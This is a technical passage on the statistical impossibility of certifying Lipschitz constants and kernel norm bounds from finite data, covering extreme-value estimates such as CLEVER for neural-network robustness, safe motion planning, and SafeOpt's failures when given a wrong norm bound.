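Limiting the range of f doesn't bound the norm either. On an interval, some functions have norm 1, vanish at every sample and stay arbitrarily close to zero elsewhere, because rapid oscillations can have a large norm even when their amplitude is tiny. These functions also extend the proof to noisy data. With t fixed, we can choose such a function g for each s so that |t·g| ≤ s everywhere, then shrink s.

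Finite data can't even establish that f has a finite norm. Wenzel and colleagues point out that if f lies outside the RKHS, ‖f̂‖ grows without bound as samples accumulate, and they consider this growth easy to detect. But ‖f̂‖ is finite for every finite data set, and a norm that has grown steadily so far may still level off.

### Tall spikes and the chance of missing them

The spikes in the noisy proof are harmless. One that is 0.0001 high lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.0001, however steep it is. A designer could reasonably stop asking for the true Lipschitz constant and settle for a number L′ that satisfies

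f(x) ≥ f(x₀) − L′·d(x, x₀) − 0.001

for all pairs of situations. This tolerates low spikes, and the threshold h can absorb the extra 0.001. The danger then comes from a tall spike that the samples miss.

Suppose the user draws n independent random samples, and each has probability p of landing in the region a spike occupies. All n samples miss the region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The dip between 0.84 and 0.86 in the previous section has p = 0.02, so 100 samples miss it 13 percent of the time. With six inputs, a region that spans a tenth of each input's range has a probability of one in a million, and a million samples miss it 37 percent of the time.

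Precise measurements don't change these numbers, because a sample outside the spike is unaffected by it. Whatever the noise, a spike changes the distribution of the data by at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ in total variation, which goes to zero as the spike narrows, even if its height stays at 0.5. Replacing s√n/(2σ) with this bound gives the same conclusion for tall spikes. A rule that returns a valid L′ with probability at least 1 − α for every Lipschitz f must return infinity with probability at least 1 − α.

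The result extends to a safe agent's decision about where to act. *Optimal subgroup selection* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) starts from clinical trials, where the goal is to find a group of patients for whom a treatment's chance of success is above a threshold for every member, not just on average. For a safety function f, the corresponding task is to return a region where f ≥ h everywhere, and to be right with probability at least 1 − α for every Lipschitz f. The paper proves that any method with this guarantee returns, with probability at least 1 − α, a region of probability zero. The proof assumes that no single situation has positive probability and that the candidate regions come from a family of limited complexity, such as boxes.

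For example, let f = 0.9 everywhere, let h = 0.8, and let the method return an interval after 100 uniformly random samples. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal cells and add a narrow dip below 0.8 in each. Any interval longer than 0.002 contains a whole cell, and so a dip. If the dips have a combined width of 0.00001, the samples miss all of them 99.9 percent of the time, leaving the data unchanged. On the function with dips, a method with α = 0.05 may return an interval longer than 0.002 at most 5 percent of the time. It may therefore do so at most 5.1 percent of the time on f = 0.9, even though that function is safe everywhere. With more cells and narrower dips, the same limit applies to ever shorter intervals.

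Reeve and colleagues conclude that no valid method beats one that ignores the data. They then assume a known bound on the constant, and later study extra conditions under which the bound can be obtained from data.

### One-sided inference

Statisticians have known results of this kind since Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956), which dealt with the mean of an unknown distribution. Wasserman (2019) calls a confidence set "completely nonparametric" if it contains the true value with the required probability for every distribution, and notes that Bahadur and Savage ruled out any nontrivial set of this kind for the mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) state in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that no bounded confidence interval for the mean exists without some restriction on the distribution.

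A rare extreme value can affect a mean much as the spike affects the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 has mean 0.5, and one draw in a million is replaced by a billion. The mean rises to about 1,000, but a sample of 1,000 draws has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the extreme value. A huge negative value could lower the mean in the same way, so the data give neither an upper nor a lower bound. Restricting the values to between 0 and 1 solves the problem for the mean, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies. The same restriction on f leaves its Lipschitz constant unbounded, because f can still change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

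Finite data can give a valid lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies other quantities with this property, such as the number of modes, or peaks, of an unknown probability density. A user can state with 95 percent confidence that the density has at least three modes, but generally can't state that it has at most three. The density may always have extra peaks too small to show up in the data, while a small change can't remove a prominent peak. This asymmetry is called semicontinuity.

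The Lipschitz constant has the same property. If a sequence of functions approaches f at every point, their slopes between any two points approach the slope of f between those points. So f can't be steeper than the functions that approach it, but it can be much flatter, for example when those functions have steep spikes that shrink to nothing.

Donoho's procedure collects all distributions close enough to the data and takes the smallest value of the quantity among them. Keslin's lower confidence bound works the same way, with functions in place of distributions. The Lipschitz constants of the functions that pass Keslin's test have no finite upper bound, because functions with tiny, arbitrarily steep spikes fit the data equally well. Donoho's results concern densities and don't by themselves prove the Lipschitz case, but *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites them for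 the closely related point that usually no nontrivial confidence band is valid for arbitrary curves.

Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that the class of densities with a single mode is "discernible". This does not contradict Donoho, because their definition requires only that, with probability 1, a classification rule makes finitely many mistakes as data accumulate. By that standard, exact measurements that gradually fill the input space can also determine whether L ≤ 2. The rule answers yes until some pair of points has a slope above 2, and no from then on. If the true constant is above 2, the rule is wrong only for a finite time, but while it answers yes, the user cannot tell whether it is wrong.

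### When the user already has a bound

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, considers a user who does have a regularity bound. The user wants a confidence interval for a density at one point and knows that the density's k-th derivative is at most M. Low proves that if the interval must be valid for every density satisfying this bound, its expected length can shrink no faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)), where n is the sample size. This holds even if the true density is much smoother than the bound requires and has infinitely many derivatives. With k = 1, halving the length takes about eight times as much data.

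The proof again uses pairs of functions that the data barely distinguish. If two such functions have different values at the point, a valid interval must usually contain both values, whichever function is true. The estimate itself can still benefit from smoothness, although Low remarks that "it may be impossible to make a data dependent claim" about its accuracy.

Genovese and Wasserman extend the result to regression with Gaussian noise. For functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most M, the narrowest valid confidence band has a width of order (Mσ²·log n/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and a band of fixed width does about as well as any that adjusts to the data. The data determine the band's center, but its width depends on the assumed M and doubles when M increases eightfold. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) finds the same cube-root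 dependence on M for an interval at a single point, and stresses that M is unknown in most applications. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that band widths are essentially arbitrary because such assumptions are "loosely held and difficult to check".

They trace the difficulty to functions that are close to a smooth one on average but far from it at isolated points. A safety function with a narrow hazard fits this description fairly well. Neither they nor Low set out to bound a regularity constant, but their results agree with the earlier one about a known ceiling M. If data could reliably lower M whenever the true function is smooth, a user could use half the data to lower M and the other half to compute a shorter interval, which Low's theorem rules out.

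### What samples can certify

Data can still support some guarantees that hold for every f, including lower bounds on L and guarantees about how common steep slopes or unsafe situations are. The second kind relies on the miss probability.

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, and none of the trials produces it. The probability of this outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent upper bound on p, find the value at which the outcome would have only a 5 percent chance:

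(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 300, the exact bound is 0.00994 and the approximation is 0.01.

The rule also explains the earlier guarantee that 300 samples keep the share of steeper pairs below 1 percent. The 300 pairs must be independent, so no situation can be used twice. The user can fix a slope threshold in advance or take the largest slope among the 300 pairs, because the share of all pairs steeper than that maximum exceeds p with probability at most (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

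The remaining pairs can still be much steeper. For the function with the dip between 0.84 and 0.86, about 0.36 percent of random pairs have a slope above a threshold of 5. A sample of 300 pairs contains none of these about a third of the time. The resulting bound of 1 percent on their share is then correct, but the true Lipschitz constant is 50.

The same calculation works for single situations. If 300 random situations are all safe, then with 95 percent confidence at most 1 percent of situations are unsafe. An agent that will meet situations from the same distribution can use this bound directly, without a Lipschitz constant. However, the tolerable share of catastrophes may be far below 1 percent, and confirming a lower bound would require many more trials. An agent that searches for unusual settings, as an optimizer does, may also spend most of its time in the unsafe situations.

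*Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) replaces the steepest slope with an average one, because a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The local slope at x is the steepest slope between x and any other point, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest local slope. The "strong mean" is the average of the local slopes over the sampling distribution. The "weak mean" W is the largest value of t·P(local slope ≥ t) over all t, so the probability of a local slope of t or more is at most W/t.

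If situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the function with the tent of half-width 0.004 has a Lipschitz constant of 250, a strong mean of about 11.7 and a weak mean of 2. Making the tent ten times narrower raises the Lipschitz constant to 2,500 and the strong mean to about 16.3, but the weak mean stays at 2. A function with a jump has an infinite Lipschitz constant and strong mean, but its weak mean can be finite.

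These averages are far less sensitive to one spike, but finite data still can't bound them from above for an unknown f. The strong mean grows without limit as an unseen tent narrows, though only logarithmically. The weak mean grows as tents are added, and their combined width can stay small enough for the samples to miss them all.

Ashlagi and colleagues avoid this obstacle by measuring the average smoothness of a function the learner has fitted, which the learner knows completely. As samples accumulate, the learner can verify with increasing confidence that the fitted function is smooth on average. Its average error on new situations is then close to its average error on the data, with no assumption about the smoothness of f. Their bound shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/8) in one dimension, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. Because the guarantee covers only the average error, a fitted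 function with an average error of 0.001 could still equal 1 where f equals 0 throughout a region of probability 0.001.

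## Extreme-value estimates of a Lipschitz constant

The largest observed slope can't exceed the Lipschitz constant L, but how far below L it lies can't be determined from the data alone. The extreme-value method assumes that the largest slopes in repeated samples follow a distribution with a finite upper limit. It fits that distribution to the data and takes the upper limit as the estimate of L, so the estimate depends on an assumption about slopes that nobody has sampled. Researchers have used the method to score the robustness of neural networks and to plan robot movements, in some cases with a stated probability that the estimate is at least L.

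### The three limiting distributions

Suppose we draw n slopes independently at random and keep the largest. As n grows, this maximum concentrates near the top of the possible range, so statisticians shift and stretch its distribution to keep the shape visible. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the rescaled distribution approaches any limit other than a single point, that limit belongs to one of three families. With G(z) as the probability that the maximum is at most z, they are:

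- Gumbel: G(z) = exp(−exp(−(z − a)/b)) for every z
- Fréchet: G(z) = exp(−((z − a)/b)^(−c)) for z above a, and 0 below
- reverse Weibull: G(z) = exp(−((a − z)/b)^c) for z below a, and 1 above

The scale b and the shape c are positive. Gumbel and Fréchet variables can take arbitrarily large values, whereas a reverse Weibull variable never exceeds the endpoint a. No slope exceeds L, so the fitted endpoint is the estimate of L.

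The reverse Weibull arises when a random slope lies within t of L with probability about C·t^c for small t. All n slopes then stay below L − t with probability (1 − C·t^c)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nC·t^c). Substituting z = L − t gives the reverse Weibull formula, with a = L and b = (nC)^(−1/c).

For f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the slope at a random point x is 2x, which is uniform between 0 and 2. It lies within t of the upper endpoint, 2, with probability t/2, so c = 1. The slope between two random points, x + x′, has the same upper endpoint but lies within t of it with probability t²/2, so c = 2.

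The shape parameter c measures how scarce slopes near the maximum are. If a function of d inputs is steepest at one interior point and its slope falls off smoothly around that point, sampling the slope at random points gives c = d/2. With 20 inputs, c is 10, and taking a thousand times as many samples only halves the distance between the largest observed slope and L. Extrapolating to the endpoint is attractive when more samples help this little.

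The maxima of bounded slopes can also have a Gumbel limit, however. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) overlook this case in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* when they argue that the limit must be reverse Weibull because a Lipschitz function has bounded slopes and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper endpoint. Suppose that at a small distance r from 0.5, a function has slope L − 1/ln(1/r). A random slope then lies within t of L with probability 2·exp(−1/t), which shrinks faster than any power of t. The maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper endpoint to use as an estimate of L. The largest of 500,000 sampled slopes falls about 0.07 short of L, and a million times as many samples would only halve the gap.

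### From batches of slopes to an endpoint

The method began in global optimization, where people often multiplied the largest observed slope by a safety factor. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1992), in *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization*, exhibited a class of functions of one variable for which this procedure misses the optimum, however large the factor. Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, proposed fitting a distribution instead. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets out their steps:

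1. Draw n random pairs of inputs, compute the slope between the members of each pair, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this m times, which gives m batch maxima.
3. Fit the three parameters a, b and c of a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
4. Report a as the estimate of L.

Later users usually do the third step by maximum likelihood, looking for the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. For this family, the likelihood has no overall peak because, for any c below 1, it grows without limit as a approaches the largest observed maximum. Software therefore has to use a local peak or restrict c, and different choices can give different endpoints.

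The method works very well on x². If we draw 500 batches of 1,000 random points each and record the slope 2x at every point, nearly all of the 500 batch maxima lie between 1.99 and 2, and a good fit puts the endpoint within about 0.001 of the true constant.

Now add a triangular spike of height 0.5 to this function, in a region that a random point hits with probability one in a million. The spike is a millionth wide, so its sides have a slope of about a million, which raises L to about a million. All 500,000 points miss the spike with probability (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or about 61 percent. In that case, the fit returns 2 again and looks just as good as before.

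This doesn't contradict the limit theorem, which describes what happens as the batches grow without limit. If each batch held many millions of points, nearly every batch would include some from the spike, and the maxima would be close to a million. With 1,000 points, a batch maximum reflects the slopes outside the spike. The theorem gives no batch size that is large enough for every function.

### What a goodness-of-fit test can detect

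Users commonly check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value z, the test compares the share of maxima at or below z with the share the fitted distribution predicts. It rejects the fit if the largest gap between the two is too large to attribute to chance. With 500 maxima and the usual 5 percent significance level, the largest acceptable gap is about 6 percentage points.

That tolerance leaves the endpoint almost undetermined when c is large. For example, the reverse Weibull distribution with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 50 and the one with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 100 have values of G(z) that never differ by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Both would pass the test on the same 500 maxima, most of which would lie close to 1, yet the first implies L = 1.5 and the second L = 2. Distinguishing them with this test would take hundreds of thousands of batches.

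The test is also less likely to reject a distribution fitted to the same maxima, since the fit has already made the gap small. And because it uses only the sampled slopes, it can't reject a fit for leaving out the spike. The test is worth running because it can expose a badly chosen distribution, but passing doesn't show that the endpoint is correct.

### CLEVER: scoring neural networks

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adapted the method to image classifiers to measure their resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They named the result CLEVER. Let g(x) be the network's score for the class it originally assigned, minus its score for some rival class. The network can switch to the rival class only if g falls to zero. If g has Lipschitz constant L within a distance R of the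 original image x₀, then no alteration smaller than both g(x₀)/L and R can bring g to zero. This is the safe-radius rule with a threshold of zero and no noise.

CLEVER samples batches of random points within R of x₀ and computes the length of the gradient of g at each point. The largest such length in the region equals L. To estimate L, CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and takes the distribution's upper endpoint, a. It then returns the score g(x₀)/a, capped at R. If a is too low, the score is too high and the network looks safer than it is.

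Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points for each image and rival class, or 512,000 gradients. They tested 11 networks on the MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet image collections. Depending on the network, rival class and distance measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the fit for between 0 and 6.7 percent of the images, and in most settings for at most 1 percent. A calibrated test at the 5 percent level should reject about 5 percent of fits even when the assumed distribution is right, so this test appears to have been too lenient.

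Weng and colleagues also prove a theorem that weakens the justification for using the limit distribution. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The theorem shows that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the length of the gradient takes only finitely many values. A large enough batch will almost certainly contain the highest value, so the maxima converge to that value and none of the three families applies. The reverse Weibull may still describe the maxima of batches of 1,024 points well, but the limit theorem does not establish this.

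To check the scores, Weng and colleagues ran attacks, which are algorithms that search for adversarial examples. A score is wrong as a lower bound if an attack succeeds with a smaller alteration. When they measured alterations by straight-line distance, the strongest attack succeeded with one smaller than the score for at most 4 percent of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 15 to 25 percent on Inception-v3, depending on the rival class. When they measured alterations by the largest change to any single input value, no attack did so on any of these three ImageNet networks.

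Weng and colleagues note that the violations on Inception-v3 were fairly small. That is reassuring if the score is treated as an estimate, but even a small violation disproves a certificate. These results date from 2018, and stronger attacks on the same networks could only increase the number of scores shown to be wrong.

CLEVER did better at comparing networks. On CIFAR, one proposed defense replaced the ReLU units with versions whose output has an upper limit. The average CLEVER score fell from 0.072 to 0.045, which suggested that the defense had made the network easier to attack. The average alteration that the strongest attack needed also fell, from 0.195 to 0.159.

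Wood and Zhang's original procedure did much worse on these networks. For a CIFAR network with randomly chosen rival classes, the attack needed an average alteration of 0.372. CLEVER gave an average score of 0.146, whereas the older method gave 2.497, nearly seven times the average alteration that succeeded. This is probably because each image consists of 3,072 numbers. In so many dimensions, the line between two random points is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is typically only 1 or 2 percent of the steepest slope. The fitted distribution has to extrapolate from these small slopes to the steepest one, and here its estimate was far too low. Sampling gradients avoids this problem because a gradient already points in the steepest direction.

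Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500. They suggest adding batches until the score stops changing much, which saves time because a single batch took up to 8.9 seconds on their GPU. However, a stable score can still be too high.

### The staircase counterexample and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network on which CLEVER fails. It is an ordinary, easily fooled network with an added step that rounds each input value up to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This step barely affects the network's behavior. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost surely zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network's output as constant and gives the network the highest possible score.

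CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase isn't one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in a hundred billion of each step, the rounding function has a finite Lipschitz constant of a hundred billion. For a CIFAR image, 512,000 samples involve about 1.6 billion input values, and there is about a 98 percent chance that none of them falls on a ramp. In that case, every gradient CLEVER samples is zero.

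Goodfellow's more general objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Attacks can miss adversarial examples because they rely on gradients that may be uninformative, and CLEVER can fail for the same reason. He adds that numerical rounding can flatten gradients by accident. A user with a good CLEVER score therefore can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can keep the rounding in the network but compute gradients as if it had changed nothing. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations that hide gradients: cutting each color value from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. With random rival classes, the average score was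 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. Weng and colleagues also partly answered the objection about numerical rounding, since CLEVER uses the network's raw scores rather than the final probabilities, whose gradients can vanish.

This repair deals with the staircase as a practical trick, but it doesn't answer the objection about bounds, because the user has to know which component hides the gradients. A network may have a rare steep region just from its training, and then there is no component to leave out.

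The repaired score also isn't a lower bound for the network with the transformation in place. Reducing a color value to 3 bits turns 31 into 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a one-level change in the image can become a 32-level change in what the rest of the network receives. The sampled gradients bound the network's response to changes in the rounded image, and the safe radius for the original image could be much smaller than the score.

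The reply also introduces a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the exact gradient at x₀ and an extreme-value estimate of the largest curvature nearby, which limits how fast the gradient can change. On a CIFAR network, the average scores were close to those of the original method, and both were below the average size of the alterations an attack needed. But sampling can miss a small region of high curvature, just as it can miss a small steep region.

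### Guarantees in control and motion planning

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, attach an explicit probability to an extreme-value estimate. Their planner uses a learned model of how a robot moves. The model is accurate near its training data, and they want to bound its error elsewhere. If the difference between the true and the learned dynamics has Lipschitz constant L, the model's error at a new point is at most its error at a training point plus L times the distance between the two points. The planner keeps the robot in a region where this bound is small, and farther from obstacles than the bound.

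To get a value of L that is high enough with probability ρ, they fit the reverse Weibull distribution, run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and add a margin to the endpoint. The margin is the standard error of the fitted endpoint multiplied by a factor from the normal distribution, which is 1.96 for their choice of ρ = 0.975. The method needs three Lipschitz constants, so they give the overall probability of safety as ρ³, or about 92.7 percent. That figure depends on the following assumptions:

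- The true dynamics are deterministic. Random variation would create false slopes without limit.
- The samples are independent draws from the region of interest.
- The batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. Knuth and colleagues accept this if the test doesn't reject it.
- The batches are infinitely large. They acknowledge that the probability is valid only in this limit.
- The error in the fitted endpoint is normally distributed. Standard theory supports this for many batches if c is above 2, but not for every smaller c.
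- The three estimates rest on independent samples. This hardly matters, because without it the probability would still be at least 92.5 percent.

The margin allows for variation in the fitted endpoint from one set of batches to another, but not for a region that every batch missed. If the samples miss the spike added to x², the fitted endpoint has a tiny standard error, and the method returns a number close to 2 as its 97.5 percent upper bound on a constant of about a million. The planner may also estimate L several times while it enlarges the trusted region, stopping at the first estimate that makes the error bound small enough. This favors estimates that happen to be low, and ρ doesn't account for that bias.

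In simulations of a system with two state variables, the robot strayed at most 0.199 from its planned path over 70 trials, within the guaranteed limit of 0.215. A simulated quadrotor strayed by only about 0.01, against a guaranteed limit of 0.134, and never hit an obstacle in 500 plans. A planner that ignored the error bound often lost track of its path and in one example hit an obstacle, so staying close to the training data helps. But the quadrotor would have stayed within its limit even if the true L had been well above the estimate, which makes these trials a weak test of the estimate.

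Kazemi and colleagues aim for a broader guarantee. They replace an unknown system with a finite model built from sampled trajectories and design a controller for that model. Their guarantee covers the whole state space with confidence 1 − β, whereas the guarantees they compare it with tolerate errors on a small part of the space. To achieve this, they tighten every constraint by an amount proportional to L, which they estimate by the extreme-value method without adding a margin. The proof treats L as known, so β does not account for the chance that the estimate is too low. They note that a model built directly from the estimated constant would have no formal guarantee, but their own guarantee also depends on the estimate because it sets the size of the tightening.

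The method is still in use. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* calls the Lipschitz constant "critical prior knowledge" for its algorithm and suggests estimating it from archived data with Wood and Zhang's procedure. Chakrabarty and colleagues had avoided that procedure because it assumes the form of the slope distribution in advance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of work on neural networks, describes extreme-value methods as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. It points to slower methods that compute guaranteed bounds from a network's weights. A designer can't simply switch to those methods to certify an unknown safety function, because it has no weights to inspect.

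## Estimating a kernel norm

Data alone give only a lower bound on a kernel norm, so every method that derives an upper bound from data also assumes something about how f behaves between the samples.

### The norm of the interpolant

The kernel interpolant f̂ is the smallest-norm function through noise-free data. If the measured values are y₁, …, yₙ, a user can find the weights α₁, …, αₙ of its n bumps by solving n linear equations, and then compute its norm from

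‖f̂‖² = α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ.

If f is in the RKHS, ‖f̂‖ can't exceed ‖f‖. A new measurement can raise ‖f̂‖ but not lower it, because every function that fits the larger data set also fits the smaller one. As the samples fill the input space, ‖f̂‖ converges to ‖f‖.

Take f(x) = sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, with the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), which Wenzel and colleagues call Matérn 0. For this kernel and interval, the norm has a simple formula:

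‖f‖² = ½ · [f(−1)² + f(1)² + ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx].

The norm of f is ‖f‖ = 4.4988. With five evenly spaced samples, including both ends of the interval, every measured value is 0, so f̂ is zero everywhere and its norm is 0. Nine samples give a norm of 4.04, 17 give 4.38 and 33 give 4.47.

With noisy data, even the lower bound becomes unreliable. If f is zero everywhere, its norm is zero, but a curve fitted to noisy measurements of it has a positive norm. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) still found that the norm of the fitted curve approached the true norm from below as samples accumulated. They warn that using the fitted curve's norm directly would make a learning system too optimistic.

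### From a norm bound to an error band

Putting a norm bound B in place of the unknown ‖f‖ in the earlier error bound for noise-free data shows that f(x) lies within

P(x) · √(B² − ‖f̂‖²)

of f̂(x). The noise-free standard deviation P(x) depends on the kernel and on where the samples lie, but not on the measured values. In the earlier example with a single measurement of 0.9 at x = 0, the interpolant at x = 0.2 is about 0.55 and P is about 0.80. With B = 1, f(0.2) must lie between 0.20 and 0.89. With B = 2, the band runs from −0.87 to 1.97, which says nothing about a probability.

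With noisy measurements, the center of the band is the Gaussian process's mean prediction, and its half-width is β times the standard deviation. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version in which

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of samples, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A user can compute everything after the plus sign from the data and a noise model, but has to supply B.

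Newer error bands still need a bound B on the function's kernel norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) relaxes the usual noise conditions but assumes B is known, which it notes is common in this literature. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) assumes known bounds on the norms of both the function and the noise.

### SafeOpt with a wrong norm

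In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe optimization algorithm that uses such a band. Researchers have since applied it to robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Like LoSBO, it starts from a few settings known to be safe. At each step, it accepts a new setting if, for at least one setting it already considers safe, the lower edge of the band minus L times the distance between the two settings is at least the threshold h. It then tests the setting where the band is widest, choosing among the accepted settings that might be the best or might allow it to accept more.

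Fiedler and colleagues tested the common shortcut of using a fixed β. They built random functions from a Gaussian kernel, each with a norm of exactly 10. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 out of 10,000 data sets, and the number of failures varied widely between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with each of three bands. It tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, in 1,338 runs with the proper formula but a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, and in no runs with the true norm. The setting δ = 0.01 would have allowed about 100 such runs.

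That function was the worst of 100. The results below cover all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. Final performance is the value of the best setting found, scaled so that the threshold is 0 percent and the true maximum is 100 percent.

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
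| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| True norm, 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The norm of 2.5 would have passed a test based on averages, because its average failure rate, 0.859 percent, is below the guaranteed limit of 1 percent. But that limit applies to each function separately, and a user has only one function. Raising the norm to be safe widens the band and prevents more runs from starting. Even the true norm made the band so wide that 30 percent of runs never started, and doubling it raised that share to 68 percent.

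A correct norm doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues also gave SafeOpt the true norm but a length scale four times too long. The same function has a larger norm under a longer length scale, so the supplied value was too low for the kernel in use. They report unsafe tests in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the overall rate can't exceed the rate on the worst function, but either would be far above 1 percent.

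### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

LoSBO, the last row of the table, doesn't need the norm because it judges safety with the safe-radius rule. A bad prediction from its Gaussian process can only waste a test, so users can adjust β freely to speed up the search. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could get stuck on some unusual functions, though they never saw this happen.

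Fiedler and colleagues' main argument for using a Lipschitz constant instead of a kernel norm bound is that engineers can interpret it, and often know something about how fast a quantity such as temperature can change. They went through the known formulas for the kernel norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge of this kind into a number. Some give only lower bounds, and others require the whole function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if their safety depends on a norm bound.

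Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are usually unknown as well, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right about estimation, and Fiedler and colleagues themselves rule out estimating the constant from test runs. The two groups disagree about how often a designer knows the constant from some other source. The results in the table don't help answer that question, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, by taking its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 percent. They also gave LoSBO the noise bound.

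### Cross-validation and likelihood fitting

Many users of kernel methods let software fit the kernel's parameters, such as its length scale and overall scale, and then trust the resulting band without ever choosing a norm bound.

One way to fit these parameters is cross-validation. The user splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them and measures its prediction error on the tenth. After testing on each part once, the user averages the errors and keeps the parameters with the lowest average. This is a sound way to choose a model for predicting new points from the same source. But a norm bound has to limit the largest error anywhere, which can be large even when the average is tiny. For the earlier safety function with a narrow dip from 0.9 to 0.4, a model that predicts 0.9 everywhere has an average error of 0.005 and a largest error of 0.5. If the samples miss the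 dip, the measured error is zero.

Prediction errors also don't determine the kernel's overall scale. Multiplying the kernel by 4 doesn't change the noise-free interpolant or any prediction error, but it doubles the standard deviation and halves the norm of f. To learn anything about the width of the band, the user has to count how many held-out values fall outside it, though this count doesn't show how far outside they fall.

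*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024), which certifies the safety of simulated systems, relies on an empirical check of this general kind. It computes norm bounds with a method by Hashimoto and colleagues, raises them to be cautious, and tests the resulting error bounds. The error bounds held in every case, which is reassuring about those systems to the extent that the tests covered them well.

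Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) write in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that likelihood fitting is far more common than cross-validation. Likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the measured values most probable under a Gaussian process. With few data, long and short length scales often fit the measurements about equally well. The software returns the most likely length scale, and if that is too long, the error band is too narrow between samples.

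Capone and colleagues measured how often held-out values fell outside a band of 1.41 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. About 16 percent would if the model were right. On a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with 300 training points, only 1 percent did. On Boston house prices, the share was 41 percent with 50 training points and 48 percent with 450. On data from a robot arm with 21 inputs, it was 97 percent even with 10,000 training points. Noise may account for part of the robot-arm figure, because the held-out values are noisy and the band is meant for the noise-free function.

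Their remedy is to compute a range of plausible length scales and use the shortest one for the band. This cut the misses on the robot arm to between 1 and 8 percent, but 35 percent of the house prices still fell outside the band with 450 training points. The guarantee assumes that f is drawn from a Gaussian process whose parameters are drawn from a prior chosen by the user. It also requires a much wider band, which Capone and colleagues considered impractical and left out of their experiments. They see no comparable way to obtain a range of length scales when f is a fixed function with a bounded norm.

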